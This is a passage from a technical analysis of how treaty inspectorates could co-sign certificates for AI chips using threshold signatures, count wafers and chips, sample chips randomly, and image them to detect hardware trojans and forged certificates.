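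One signer could cheat when announcing its public key. Suppose inspectorates A and B have announced *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, and C then announces *yG* − *Q*₁ − *Q*₂. The three keys add up to *yG*, so C, which knows *y*, can sign for all three. But C doesn't know the private key for the public key it announced, so the others can prevent this by requiring each signer to prove that it knows its own private key (proof of possession).

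*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes CoSi, a system that uses merged Schnorr signatures. An authority sends each statement it wants to issue to a large group of independent witnesses, who check what they can, record the statement and sign it. The requests travel down a tree of machines, and each machine adds up the answers from below and passes the total up. The final signature is usually shorter than 100 bytes. It comes with a record of the missing witnesses, so the checking software can leave their public keys out of the total.

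These witnesses have less control than the inspectorates in a co-signing scheme. The authority decides what to issue, and if one witness refuses to sign, it is just recorded as missing. The witnesses often can't tell whether a statement is true. They mainly help by making statements public. Someone who has stolen the authority's key must either control enough witnesses or show the false statement to honest ones, who will record it. Syta and colleagues suggest that the operators of top-level domains could co-sign the DNSSEC root zone in this way.

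Universities, other chipmakers and dozens of governments could do the same for AI chips. None of them could tell whether a certificate belonged to a real chip, but their records would show how many certificates the chipmaker had issued. Anyone could then compare that number with the inspectors' count of chips.

Multi-party signing would be fast enough for the factory in the earlier example, which needs one certificate every 7.2 seconds. Syta and colleagues collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip. Collecting the signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A treaty with three inspectorates has far fewer signers, so it has little reason to merge their signatures.

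### Splitting a key into shares

In a threshold signature there is one public key, and nobody holds the whole private key. The mathematics comes from Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks another random number, say 3, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* modulo 17.

The three shares are *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14. Two points determine a straight line, so any two people with shares can work out *f*(0). The first two compute *f*(0) = 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

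One share reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of 8 knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1, and there is exactly one such line for each of the 17 possible secrets. Requiring three people instead of two takes a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line, and each additional person required adds the next power of *x*.

In general, each participant *i* multiplies their share by a public number λᵢ, which depends only on who is taking part, and the results add up to the secret. The number λᵢ is the product of the fractions *j*/(*j* − *i*) for every other participant *j*. For the first two people, this gives 2 and −1. For the first and third, it gives 3/2 and −1/2, which are 10 and 8 modulo 17. Multiplying these by their shares, 8 and 14, gives 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which is again 5 modulo 17.

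Whoever picked the line still knows the secret, and so does anyone who sees two shares together. Distributed key generation solves the first problem by having every party pick its own line. Suppose the three parties pick 4 + 6*x*, 9 + 12*x* and 9 + 2*x*. Each party privately sends every other party the value of its own line at the recipient's number. The first party receives 4 and 11, adds its own 10, and gets 25, which is 8 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 5 + 3*x* modulo 17, a line that nobody has seen.

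A dishonest party could send inconsistent values. To prevent this, each party multiplies the curve point *G* by each of its line's two coefficients and publishes the two resulting points, and the recipients check their values against them. The group's public key is the sum of the published points for the constant terms. As with the jointly made chip keys, the parties should commit to their points before revealing them.

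### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST solves the second problem for Schnorr signatures. Its specification, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), represents the consensus of an internet research group but is not a standard. It leaves key generation to the user and assumes that each signer already has a share *d*ᵢ of the private key *d*.

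1. Each signer picks two fresh random numbers, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ, and sends the points *U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ*G* and *V*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ*G* to a coordinator. These points are the nonce commitments.
2. The coordinator sends the certificate and the full list of points to every signer.
3. For each signer, everyone computes a binding factor ρᵢ, which is a hash of the group's public key, the certificate, the list of points and that signer's number. They then add up *U*ᵢ + ρᵢ*V*ᵢ for all the signers to get *R*. A hash of *R*, the public key and the certificate gives the challenge *c*.
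4. Each signer returns a signature share, *z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + ρᵢ*v*ᵢ + λᵢ*d*ᵢ*c*, and deletes its two random numbers.
5. The coordinator adds the shares to get *z* and publishes the signature (*R*, *z*).

The λᵢ*d*ᵢ terms add up to *d*, so *z* is the same number a single signer with the whole key would compute. In the toy example, the shares are 8 and 11. If the challenge is 4 and the signers' random parts, *u*ᵢ + ρᵢ*v*ᵢ, are 6 and 9, the first signer returns 6 + 2 × 8 × 4 = 70, which is 2 modulo 17. The second returns 9 − 11 × 4 = −35, which is 16 modulo 17. These add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17. A single signer with the secret 5 would get 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 1 modulo 17. The random parts hide the shares from the coordinator.

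The binding factor ties each signer's random numbers to one certificate and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the signers' responses into a signature on something nobody had approved. The coordinator can't forge a signature, but it chooses what to send for signing, so each signer has to check the certificate for itself.

If the result is invalid, the coordinator can find the culprit by checking each share:

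*z*ᵢ*G* = *U*ᵢ + ρᵢ*V*ᵢ + *c*λᵢ*Q*ᵢ, where *Q*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*G*.

But the protocol cannot finish without that signer, so the remaining parties have to start again with someone else. The check also doesn't help when a signer fails to respond.

A finished signature looks the same whichever two inspectorates made it. A simple remedy is to write the signers' names into the certificate before they sign, so that an honest signer would refuse if the names were wrong, but two dishonest signers could still falsely name the third inspectorate. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a commercial scheme that binds the signers' identities to a post-quantum signature without changing its format.

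If a share is stolen, the parties can replace all the shares without changing the public key. They generate a new random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*, and add its values to the old shares. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9, and the secret is still 5. A thief who combines the stolen 8 with the second party's new share gets 2 × 8 − 2 = 14 instead of 5. This works only if the other parties erase their old shares before the thief obtains a second one.

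### Threshold ECDSA

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, but some existing systems, such as NVIDIA's switch system, use ECDSA. Two of the five FROST versions that Connolly and colleagues specify produce signatures that can be verified by existing software for the common Schnorr-type schemes Ed25519 and Ed448. A treaty could require the official's software to accept one of these schemes, but an authority that wanted to keep using ECDSA would need a threshold version of it.

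ECDSA is harder to split because *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) contains the product of two secrets, *k*⁻¹ and *d*. If two parties split these into *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *d*₁ + *d*₂, the product includes *a*₁*d*₂ and *a*₂*d*₁, which neither party can compute alone. They need another protocol that gives each of them part of these products without revealing the inputs.

Threshold ECDSA would stop a sabotaged factory appliance from leaking a chip's key through *k*, the secret random number used to sign the chip's certificate. Several parties would generate *k* together, and nobody would hold the whole authority key needed to recover *k* from the signature.

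NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public analysis. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires a threshold version of a standard signature to pass the ordinary verification procedure. It says the aim is to produce reference material and possibly recommendations, so the programme has not yet produced a standard. By mid-October, teams had presented 60 previews, and NIST had not yet set the deadlines for full submissions (NIST, 2026).

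The threshold ECDSA entries on NIST's list include the two-party schemes TECLA and Stoats, as well as KU, Trout++, Twig, DKLs, Menshen and Octopus. The list does not give their speeds or how many message rounds they need. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues ran a three-round protocol between Taipei and Virginia in 620 milliseconds, or about 0.2 seconds per round. As a rough estimate, a threshold ECDSA scheme running at that rate could use more than 30 rounds and still finish a certificate within 7.2 seconds, if the computation took little time.

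Even 7.2 seconds is stricter than necessary, because the factory has 25 chips in sockets at once and the signers can work on several certificates at the same time.

### Threshold ML-DSA

A large enough quantum computer could compute an authority's private key from its public key and issue any number of false certificates. ML-DSA is a NIST standard designed to resist this. The signer computes *z* = *y* + *cs*, much as in a Schnorr signature, but *s* is a secret list of small numbers and *y* is a random list of somewhat larger ones. If *z* falls outside a certain range, it can reveal something about *s*, so the signer discards it and starts again. Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues report in *Quorus* that a signature takes four or five attempts on average.

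Several parties have to agree whether to discard a signing attempt without showing each other the discarded value. The three threshold ML-DSA schemes submitted to NIST each solve this differently.

Mithril, Celi and colleagues' scheme, avoids Shamir's shares because they are spread across the whole range of numbers, which would make *z* too large. With three inspectorates and a threshold of two, the key is the sum of three lists of small numbers. Each pair of inspectorates shares one list, so any two together hold all three, but one alone lacks the list that the other two share.

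del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Mithril*, set out the three rounds. Each signer makes its own random list, computes a commitment from it and sends a hash of that commitment. The signers then reveal the commitments. In the last round each computes its part of *z*, and sends it only if it falls in the safe range. If everyone's part passes and the total is small enough, they have an ordinary ML-DSA signature.

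At least half of all signing attempts should succeed, so the average signature between Taipei and Virginia would take about 1.2 seconds. The signers could make 11 attempts in a row in 7.2 seconds, and all 11 would fail for about one certificate in 2,000. About two chips per shift would therefore be late, which is harmless because each chip spends three minutes in the socket. The intercontinental tests covered only the smallest version of ML-DSA.

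Mithril keeps the key safe even if all but one of the required signers are dishonest, but it does not scale well. Each inspectorate may have to send about 0.5 MB per signing attempt if there are six of them, and this could rise to 70 MB if there are eight. An authority that already has an ML-DSA key can split it, but this reduces security by 7 to 12 bits, and whoever splits the key has seen all of it. Treaty members would do better to use Mithril's distributed key generation, which takes four rounds. According to Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, which describes a competing scheme, Mithril's security proof relies on some assumptions and heuristics.

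Quorus supports any number of parties, but it uses general methods for computing on shared secrets, which require many more messages. It also needs an honest majority among the parties that take part in each signature. At least three inspectorates must therefore take part to tolerate one dishonest one, so two of three could not sign while the third was offline.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) describes a scheme that needs only one or two rounds of communication once a request arrives. The parties prepare random numbers in advance and keep only those for which the most troublesome check can't fail, about 32% of them in the middle version of ML-DSA. The one-round version relies on a trusted enclave, such as one built with Intel's SGX. Rival states would have to trust the processor's maker, which is the kind of dependence a treaty scheme is supposed to avoid. The two-round version instead assumes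 that a majority of the parties are honest.

Each signature made with the shortcut leaks a little information about the key. Kao and Chang therefore require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. They argue that this is early enough, but part of their argument relies on a model of the leak rather than a proof. A factory making 4,000 chips per shift would need a new key after four shifts, so each quarterly root ceremony would have to approve about 16 keys for that factory.

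| Scheme | Parties | Dishonest signers tolerated | Average rounds per signature | Estimated time between Taipei and Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | Up to 6 | All but one of those required | About 6 | 1.2 s |
| Quorus, one attempt at a time | Any number | Fewer than half | 81 | 17 s |
| Quorus, eight attempts at once | Any number | Fewer than half | 19 | 4 s |
| TALUS, without an enclave | Any number | Fewer than half | 2, before any retries | 0.4 s |

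The times for Quorus and TALUS are estimates that assume 0.2 seconds per round and exclude computing time and preparation. With three parties and the middle version of ML-DSA, each Quorus attempt takes about 9 milliseconds of computing. Preparing for each attempt takes 81 to 103 rounds and about 4 MB of data per party. At five attempts per certificate, an inspectorate would exchange roughly 80 GB per shift, which a steady 23-megabit-per-second connection could carry.

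All three schemes could therefore keep up with the factory. For three inspectorates, Mithril seems the best fit, since any two can sign without the third. The treaty's root key would sign only 20 certificates a quarter, so even the limit in TALUS would take more than 200 years to reach.

### A worked issuing policy

No published proposal for AI chips includes an issuing policy, so the one described here combines the methods above. It requires the chipmaker and at least two of three inspectorates to sign each device certificate. Bloc A and bloc B each run one inspectorate, and a neutral country runs the third.

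Enforcing this policy requires a separate signature from the chipmaker. If all four parties instead shared an ordinary threshold signature that any three could produce, the three inspectorates could issue certificates without the chipmaker. The inspectorates could add a threshold signature of their own, but with only three of them, separate signatures are simpler, work with existing ECDSA equipment, and let the official see who approved each chip.

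Suppose the factory submits a request for chip number 2,317 of a shift.

1. The chip makes its key together with both blocs' machines, and the factory's HSM signs a device certificate for it. This is the chipmaker's signature.
2. A server at the factory sends the certificate to the three inspectorates, together with the chip's identifier and a record of the exchange that produced the key.
3. Each inspectorate's computer verifies the chipmaker's signature. It confirms that the identifier was recorded at the wafer test and has no other certificate, and it searches the log for the same public key. Blocs A and B also compare the public key with the one their own machines computed. These are checks on records, and they leave open whether the chip itself is sound.
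4. The inspectorate of bloc A signs a short statement containing the certificate's hash, the name of the policy and the time. The neutral inspectorate does the same. Bloc B's signing machine is down for maintenance.
5. The server verifies both signatures, stores them in a file with the certificate, and sends a copy to all three inspectorates. The chip installs its certificate and moves to the production state. Bloc B's inspectorate can add its signature later.
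6. Months afterwards, the official starts an attestation of the chip. Her software verifies the chipmaker's chain of certificates as before. It then computes the hash of the device certificate, downloads the file of co-signatures, and checks each one against the three inspectorates' public keys. It finds valid signatures from two different inspectorates, accepts the certificate, and goes on to check the chip's report.

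Collecting the signatures between Taipei and Virginia would take about 0.2 seconds, because the inspectorates can work at the same time and don't need to exchange messages with each other.

If the chipmaker secretly signed a certificate for a laptop, the official's software would find no co-signatures and reject it. If bloc A's inspectorate also signed, there would be one co-signature, which is still too few. Duplicating that signature would not help, because the software counts inspectorates rather than signatures. If two inspectorates signed, the software would accept the laptop as an H100, and the file would show which two had signed.

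## What the signatures prove about a factory and what inspection must add

The issuing policy guards against dishonest signers but gives much less protection against a factory that lies when every inspectorate is honest. The table compares how well three controls protect against each of the three ways of deceiving the official. No published proposal for AI chips makes this comparison, so the entries are inferences from how each control works. Separate co-signatures would have the same entries as threshold signatures.

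| | Threshold signing | Witnessed provisioning | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | Stops fewer than *t* signers from issuing one, but a false request can fool honest signers | Stops most, if the witnesses can match every certificate to a working chip | Exposes a certificate whose chip nobody can produce |
| Copied key | No effect | Closes the obvious ways to make a copy, but cannot prove that there is none | Cannot find a copy, but may find a circuit that leaks the key |
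| Altered chip | No effect | Little effect, because the circuits are finished before the chip arrives | Finds some alterations, in the chips that inspectors take apart |

### Honest signers and a dishonest factory

A threshold of two out of three inspectorates prevents any one intruder or government from issuing a certificate alone. But a signer sees only the request that the factory writes. Suppose the factory wants certificates for 40 laptops. Each laptop needs an identifier from the wafer test, and the factory has spare identifiers because some chips on a wafer don't work. It records 40 dead chips as good and gives their identifiers to the laptops. If it has secretly wired the laptops to the sockets, each one makes a key with the blocs' machines just as a real chip would. Each laptop also passes the usual proof of possession, because it has the private key. The three inspectorates find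 every identifier in the wafer records, no duplicate keys and no mismatch with the blocs' machines, so they all sign. The official would see three independent signatures on a false certificate and would probably trust it more than she trusts NVIDIA's signature today.

More signers would not help, because they would all receive the same false request. The factory could also copy a key or alter a chip's circuits without lying, because the request contains nothing about either.

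Witnesses are better able to detect the laptops, because they can trace the wiring behind the sockets and test finished chips in their own reader. But they cannot rule out copied keys. According to Flashbots, there is some hope of finding an alteration because it is a physical part of the chip, but a compromised key need not leave any trace.

Any altered circuits are already in the chip when it reaches the provisioning room. Witnesses could watch a tester confirm that the chip works, but ordinary tests are poor at finding a circuit that stays inactive until someone triggers it. If the trigger is a particular 64-bit number, a tester that tried a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. The circuit can also be small. Flashbots estimates that recognizing a 64-bit number takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*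 (Petrie, 2025) puts the H100's total at 80 billion transistors.

Only physical inspection examines the circuits. It also helps a little with copied keys, because inspectors who image the silicon could look for a circuit that sends the key out.

Controls at the factory also cannot prevent someone from extracting a key after the chip has shipped, as researchers have done with processors. Flashbots suggests sending each chip a challenge at random times, every few minutes or hours, because an attacker who took the chip offline to read its key would probably miss one. These challenges would not detect an attack that left the chip running. Signing responses so often could even help an attacker who deduces the key from the chip's power use.

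### Counting wafers, chips and certificates

A count would expose the 40 laptops if it started early enough. No published proposal describes such a count, so this one is worked out from the steps between wafer and shipment.

The layout fixes how many chips a wafer holds, so the factory cannot quietly change the number. If inspectors count the wafers, they know how many dies (the separate pieces of silicon, one per chip in this example) must turn up later, either in finished products or as scrap. Here is the count for a batch of 100 wafers with 60 dies on each:

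| Stage | Number that enter | Scrapped or destroyed | Number that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Packaging | 4,500 | 250 | 4,250 |
| Provisioning | 4,250 | 250 | 4,000, each with a certificate |
| Inspectors' destructive sample | 4,000 | 4 | 3,996 shipped |

The 2,004 lost dies and 3,996 shipped chips account for all 6,000. There should be 4,000 certificates, four of which the authority has revoked. The revocations matter because someone could have copied a chip's key before the inspectors destroyed the chip. Its certificate would then be a false certificate, since the key would no longer be in any genuine chip.

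With the 40 laptops, the factory would have 4,040 certificates but only 4,000 working chips. The witnesses would find 40 packages missing and 40 more dead dies in the scrap than the records show. The factory could make all the totals agree by packaging the 40 dead dies as if they worked. The witnesses therefore also need a test that a dead chip cannot pass, such as signing a random number in their own reader. A sample of 50 chips would probably miss all 40 dead ones, but inspectors could test every chip when it arrived at a data centre, where there is no production line to keep up with.

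The scrap needs as much attention as the finished chips. If the factory declared 100 working dies defective and packaged them somewhere else, it would have 100 AI chips that the treaty body did not know about. These chips would have no certificates, but a state that wants to train a model in secret has no reason to attest to anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility that destroys them. Inspectors there would have to count the dies, or at least weigh them.

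A witness in the provisioning room cannot know that 6,000 dies existed unless someone counted the wafers at the foundry, which may be in another country. Aarne and Petrie want components to travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging, so inspectors at each site could rely on the count from the previous one. Dies from one wafer may reach the provisioning room on different days, so the totals would have to cover each batch of wafers rather than each shift. If the maker sells partly faulty chips as a cheaper model, those chips need their own line in the totals, or they could leave one product's records without entering the other's.

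The foundry might object because the count reveals its yield (the share of dies that work), which it would probably treat as a trade secret. The inspectors could keep the figures confidential and report only whether the totals agree.

### Random testers and random buyers

Altered chips would pass the count, because they are real chips with valid certificates. But the inspectors can make them less useful to an attacker, even before anyone looks at a circuit, by preventing the factory from choosing where each chip goes. Flashbots sets out a protocol for this:

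1. The seller lists the new chips in a public registry, where each chip is identified by its public key. Testers and buyers also register.
2. A random draw assigns the chips, or a fraction of them, to testers.
3. Each tester publishes a signed report on every chip, whether it passed or failed. A second tester examines any chip that failed, and some of the chips that passed go through the process again.
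4. Another random draw assigns the chips to buyers.

The repeat examinations discourage testers from approving chips without looking. Flashbots also suggests committing to the public keys of a few chips that ought to fail, then adding those chips to see whether the testers report them. A whistleblower could put down a deposit and name a particular chip for testing.

Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning chips to both testers and customers at random. If an attacker secretly controls one of four test facilities, the chance that ten altered chips all go to that facility is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. This helps only if the other three facilities would recognize an altered chip, which is doubtful if the alteration stays inactive until triggered.

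The random draw that assigns chips to buyers does not depend on anyone's ability to find alterations. A state that wants altered chips in its own data centres and buys a quarter of the factory's output would have to get the factory to alter about 4,000 chips to receive 1,000 of them. The other 3,000 would go to other buyers, any of whom might take one apart. The factory could avoid this by altering every chip, but then every chip an inspector opened would contain the alteration.

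The draw should take place after the factory has finished and registered the chips, so that it cannot prepare clean ones for the testers. The blocs could make the draw by committing to random numbers and then combining them, as they would for a key. An inspector should collect the selected chips herself, because a factory that could write the same key into two chips might otherwise hand over a clean twin of an altered chip. The twin would have the right certificate and sign correctly.

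Random assignment also needs a mix of buyers. If only one bloc bought a particular model, the factory would know where every chip of that model was going.

### How many altered chips a sample would catch

With current methods, a thorough examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, recommends combining destructive imaging with a cut-and-choose protocol. In such a protocol, the manufacturer hands over a batch without knowing which chips the inspectors will open, and customers use the rest.

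Let *p* be the probability that inspectors select any given chip, and *d* the probability that they detect an alteration in a chip they have selected. Each altered chip then escapes with probability 1 − *pd*, so the chance of catching at least one of *n* altered chips is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one chip in 1,000. In a footnote, they give this formula with *d* = 1 but wrongly describe it as the probability that no altered chip is sampled, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Their result, a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, is correct.

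| Altered chips | *p* = 0.001, *d* = 1 | *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% | 63% |

The last column matters because Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips in full. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the chance of finding an alteration that only full imaging can reveal would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

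In the formula, the chance of detection depends on how many chips the attacker alters and what share of production the inspectors examine, not on the factory's total output. Assuming the examination never misses an altered chip, inspectors who want a 95% chance of catching at least one would have to destroy about 0.3% of production if 1,000 chips were altered, and 26% if ten were.

Whether ten altered chips are a serious threat depends on their purpose. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state would have to compromise a large number of devices to get around limits on AI development, but might need only one to smuggle out a powerful model. Sampling therefore defends reasonably well against a secret training cluster but hardly at all against the theft of a model.

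The figures for *d* = 0.5 are also somewhat optimistic. They assume that inspectors who miss an alteration in one chip have an independent chance of seeing it in the next, but the same alteration will usually look the same in every chip. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the attacker has found an alteration the microscope cannot show. The chance of catching 1,000 altered chips is then 32% instead of 39%, and it could never exceed 50%, even if inspectors took apart every chip in the factory.

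Inspection that destroys the chip also produces weak evidence. Flashbots points out that nothing ties an image to a specific chip, so a dishonest inspector could frame the manufacturer with pictures of a different one. As a precaution, both blocs could watch the chip sign a random number and then stay with it until the imaging is finished.

### What a microscope can see

The best public evidence about *d* comes from tests on four real chips, with minimum feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the tests, which Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues presented in 2023. The team exposed the lowest layers of each chip chemically and mechanically, and took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. These layers contain standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each carry out a logical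 operation, and software compared each cell in the images with the design. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, changed the design files. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The three they missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

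This suggests a detection rate of about 93%, but only for changes like the ones Moos made. A careful attacker would choose changes that are harder to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to identify those changes. They compared the cells by their vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. After averaging up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, they scored every pair of types with the same width but different functions from 0 (no dots match) to 1 (all dots match).

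The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three larger feature sizes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs on that chip scored 1, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of the lookalike pairs have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

Dorschel and colleagues' method found all 40 of the original changes, although it raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. But it cannot detect the perfect lookalikes, and sharper images of the same layer would not help much, because the dots are in the same places.

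Swapping a few such cells can expose a chip's secrets. Dorschel and colleagues showed this by changing the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. Any program could then read the secrets in protected memory, including cryptographic keys, so someone could copy keys from a chip altered this way. They did not manufacture the altered processors, and a flaw this crude would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to read protected memory. A version that waited for a trigger would need more altered cells.

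Designers can fix this by avoiding every cell that has a perfect lookalike. In the 28-nanometre design, this ruled out nine types of cell and increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A dishonest factory could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell that belonged there. Under a treaty, both blocs could check the layout for excluded cells before production began.

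This remedy works only against an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. A foundry could also change the doping, and sources disagree about whether inspectors would notice. Cankaya considers it unlikely that an electron microscope would reveal such a change, while Flashbots says that destructive analysis has detected such changes. Dorschel and colleagues say that some imaging methods can show differences in doping, but that using them across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

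AI chips would be much harder to inspect than the four chips from Bochum. Petrie puts the feature sizes of AI chips below 7 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect to find more lookalikes as features shrink, though they based this on only one 28-nanometre cell library.

The size of AI chips is also a problem. At four transistors per gate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates. If the software raised a false alarm for one in 3,000, as it did in Bochum, inspectors would have more than six million alarms to check on a single chip. The real number would be lower, because many cells contain several gates and much of the chip is memory, but even one hundredth of that number would be over 60,000 alarms.

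Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest speeding up inspection by scanning a different layer on each of many copies, or by scanning only certain components, such as the security module. With one layer scanned per copy, inspectors could easily miss an alteration present in only a few chips, since they would have to scan an altered layer on one of those chips.

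Scanning only the security module seems more practical. Each security block in Petrie's proposal contains a circuit for checking signatures and has fewer than 40,000 transistors, or about 10,000 gates. At the Bochum rate, scanning one block would produce three or four false alarms. But the rest of the GPU would remain unexamined, and an alteration there might let it bypass the module.

If inspectors could examine a chip without destroying it, they could check every chip instead of a small sample. Even with a *d* of 0.5, this would give a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips, provided the misses were independent. X-rays can produce a three-dimensional image of a chip's wiring, but the highest-resolution methods need a particle accelerator, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* cites an assessment that the research is at an early stage.

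Infrared imaging is cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show roughly where there are no transistors. Flashbots considers this promising for detecting large additions, especially if designers can force any hidden circuit to be large. But the camera needs an uncovered view of the back of the chip, which some common protections against tampering would block. Someone would have to add those protections after the inspection, and the next inspector could not see whether the chip underneath was still the same.

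### When the layout is a trade secret

Inspectors also need something to compare the images with. Puschner and Becker's team had the design files because Moos had made them. For an AI chip, inspectors would need a layout made for one of the most advanced manufacturing processes. According to Flashbots, a foundry gives designers a kit of standard cells and rules for each process, under confidentiality agreements that also cover layouts made with the kit, so a company like NVIDIA could not publish such a layout. The most advanced process that Flashbots lists with an open kit has a feature size of 130 nanometres.

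Without the layout, inspectors could compare the chips with each other. This might expose a few altered chips among many good ones, but it would fail if the foundry had altered them all.

Flashbots suggests that the foundry could show the layout to a small committee, which would confirm that the layout follows from a published description of the circuits and that images of the chip match the layout. Inspectors everywhere could then use those images as their reference. A cryptographic proof might replace the committee's word, if the computation is feasible. However, the foundry would choose the committee, and a rival state would be unlikely to accept that. The foundry might also refuse to allow any images, since they reveal much the same information as the layout, and Flashbots worries that the foundry might stop working with design teams that published such proofs.

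Checking that a layout follows from a circuit description is a large task. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that layout software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design, and it may give a different result each time. They also mention reports that much of the design of leading AI chips has already been stolen. If so, disclosing the designs would give away less.

Even with full disclosure, inspectors could confirm only that the foundry built what the designer drew. If the designer had put in a backdoor, the chip would still match the layout. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer for this reason, but the parties to a treaty cannot, so experts from both blocs would have to review the design as well.

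These difficulties are a reason to put the device key in a separate security chip, such as Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processor, which would not need the most advanced process. If that chip were made at 40 nanometres or larger, inspectors would have a good chance of finding swapped cells, and the foundry would have fewer secrets to lose. Flashbots expects that some foundries could be persuaded to open their older kits, at around 28 nanometres. Inspectors would still be unable to examine the AI chip itself thoroughly.

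### Apple's outside observer

Apple has already put an outside observer into a similar process for Private Cloud Compute, which handles some of its customers' AI requests on Apple's own servers. The customers never see the servers, so they face much the same problem as the official.

Apple's announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the checks in a passage that Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes. During manufacturing, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple checks it again before allowing it into the service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and "a third-party observer not affiliated with Apple" monitors the process.

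The second check would be worth copying because an inspector at the data centre could compare the server with the earlier images and find a part replaced in transit, which a witness who saw only the factory would miss. But images of a server's components are more likely to show an added or substituted part than a change to the circuits inside a chip. The passage does not specify who the observer is or whether they can stop a server from entering service. Arcium, which develops privacy technology, comments that the arrangement also shows how much trust is involved. Apple designed the hardware and also runs the servers and the checks, so a rival state would learn little from the arrangement about whether Apple and its government were working together.

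Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware it uses, and altering or deleting an old entry would leave evidence. The software components that could leak customers' data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This requirement resembles Aarne and Petrie's paired processors, except that under a treaty the two vendors would have to come from different blocs.

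## Who holds the signing shares and what happens when they disagree

The issuing policy in the worked example requires signatures from the chipmaker and two of three inspectorates. A treaty could set other numbers, but with a given number of holders, it can make forgery harder only by making obstruction easier. If any *t* of *n* holders can sign, *t* dishonest holders can issue false certificates together, and *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block every certificate by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. The count is the same whether the holders have shares of one key or a separate key each.

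### Two blocs and some neutral holders

Under a 2-of-3 rule, two holders can forge a certificate and two can block one from being signed. Under 3-of-5, either takes three holders. Under 5-of-7, forging takes five but blocking takes only three. The safety of each rule depends on how many holders answer to the same government. The table covers the case where bloc A controls all its own holders and has an independent 10% chance of secretly winning over each neutral holder.

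| Rule | Holders from A, B and neutral countries | To forge, A also needs | Chance | To block, A also needs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The neutral | 10% | The neutral | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 2, 2, 1 | The neutral | 10% | The neutral | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 1, 1, 3 | Two neutrals | 2.8% | Two neutrals | 2.8% |
| 5 of 7 | 2, 2, 3 | All three neutrals | 0.1% | One neutral | 27% |
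| 5 of 7 | 3, 3, 1 | The neutral and one of B's holders | Depends on B | Nobody | 100% |

Giving each bloc a second holder does not protect it against the other bloc, though it helps if a machine breaks down or a thief steals a key. Adding neutral holders helps much more, provided they are independent. If the three neutral countries either all gave in to A or all refused, every chance in the third and fourth rows would be 10%, and forgery under 5 of 7 would be 100 times as likely.

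Bloc B might want a guarantee that nobody can issue a certificate without its consent. This requires fewer than *t* holders outside B, so any choice of *t* and *n* that gives B this guarantee also lets it veto every certificate.
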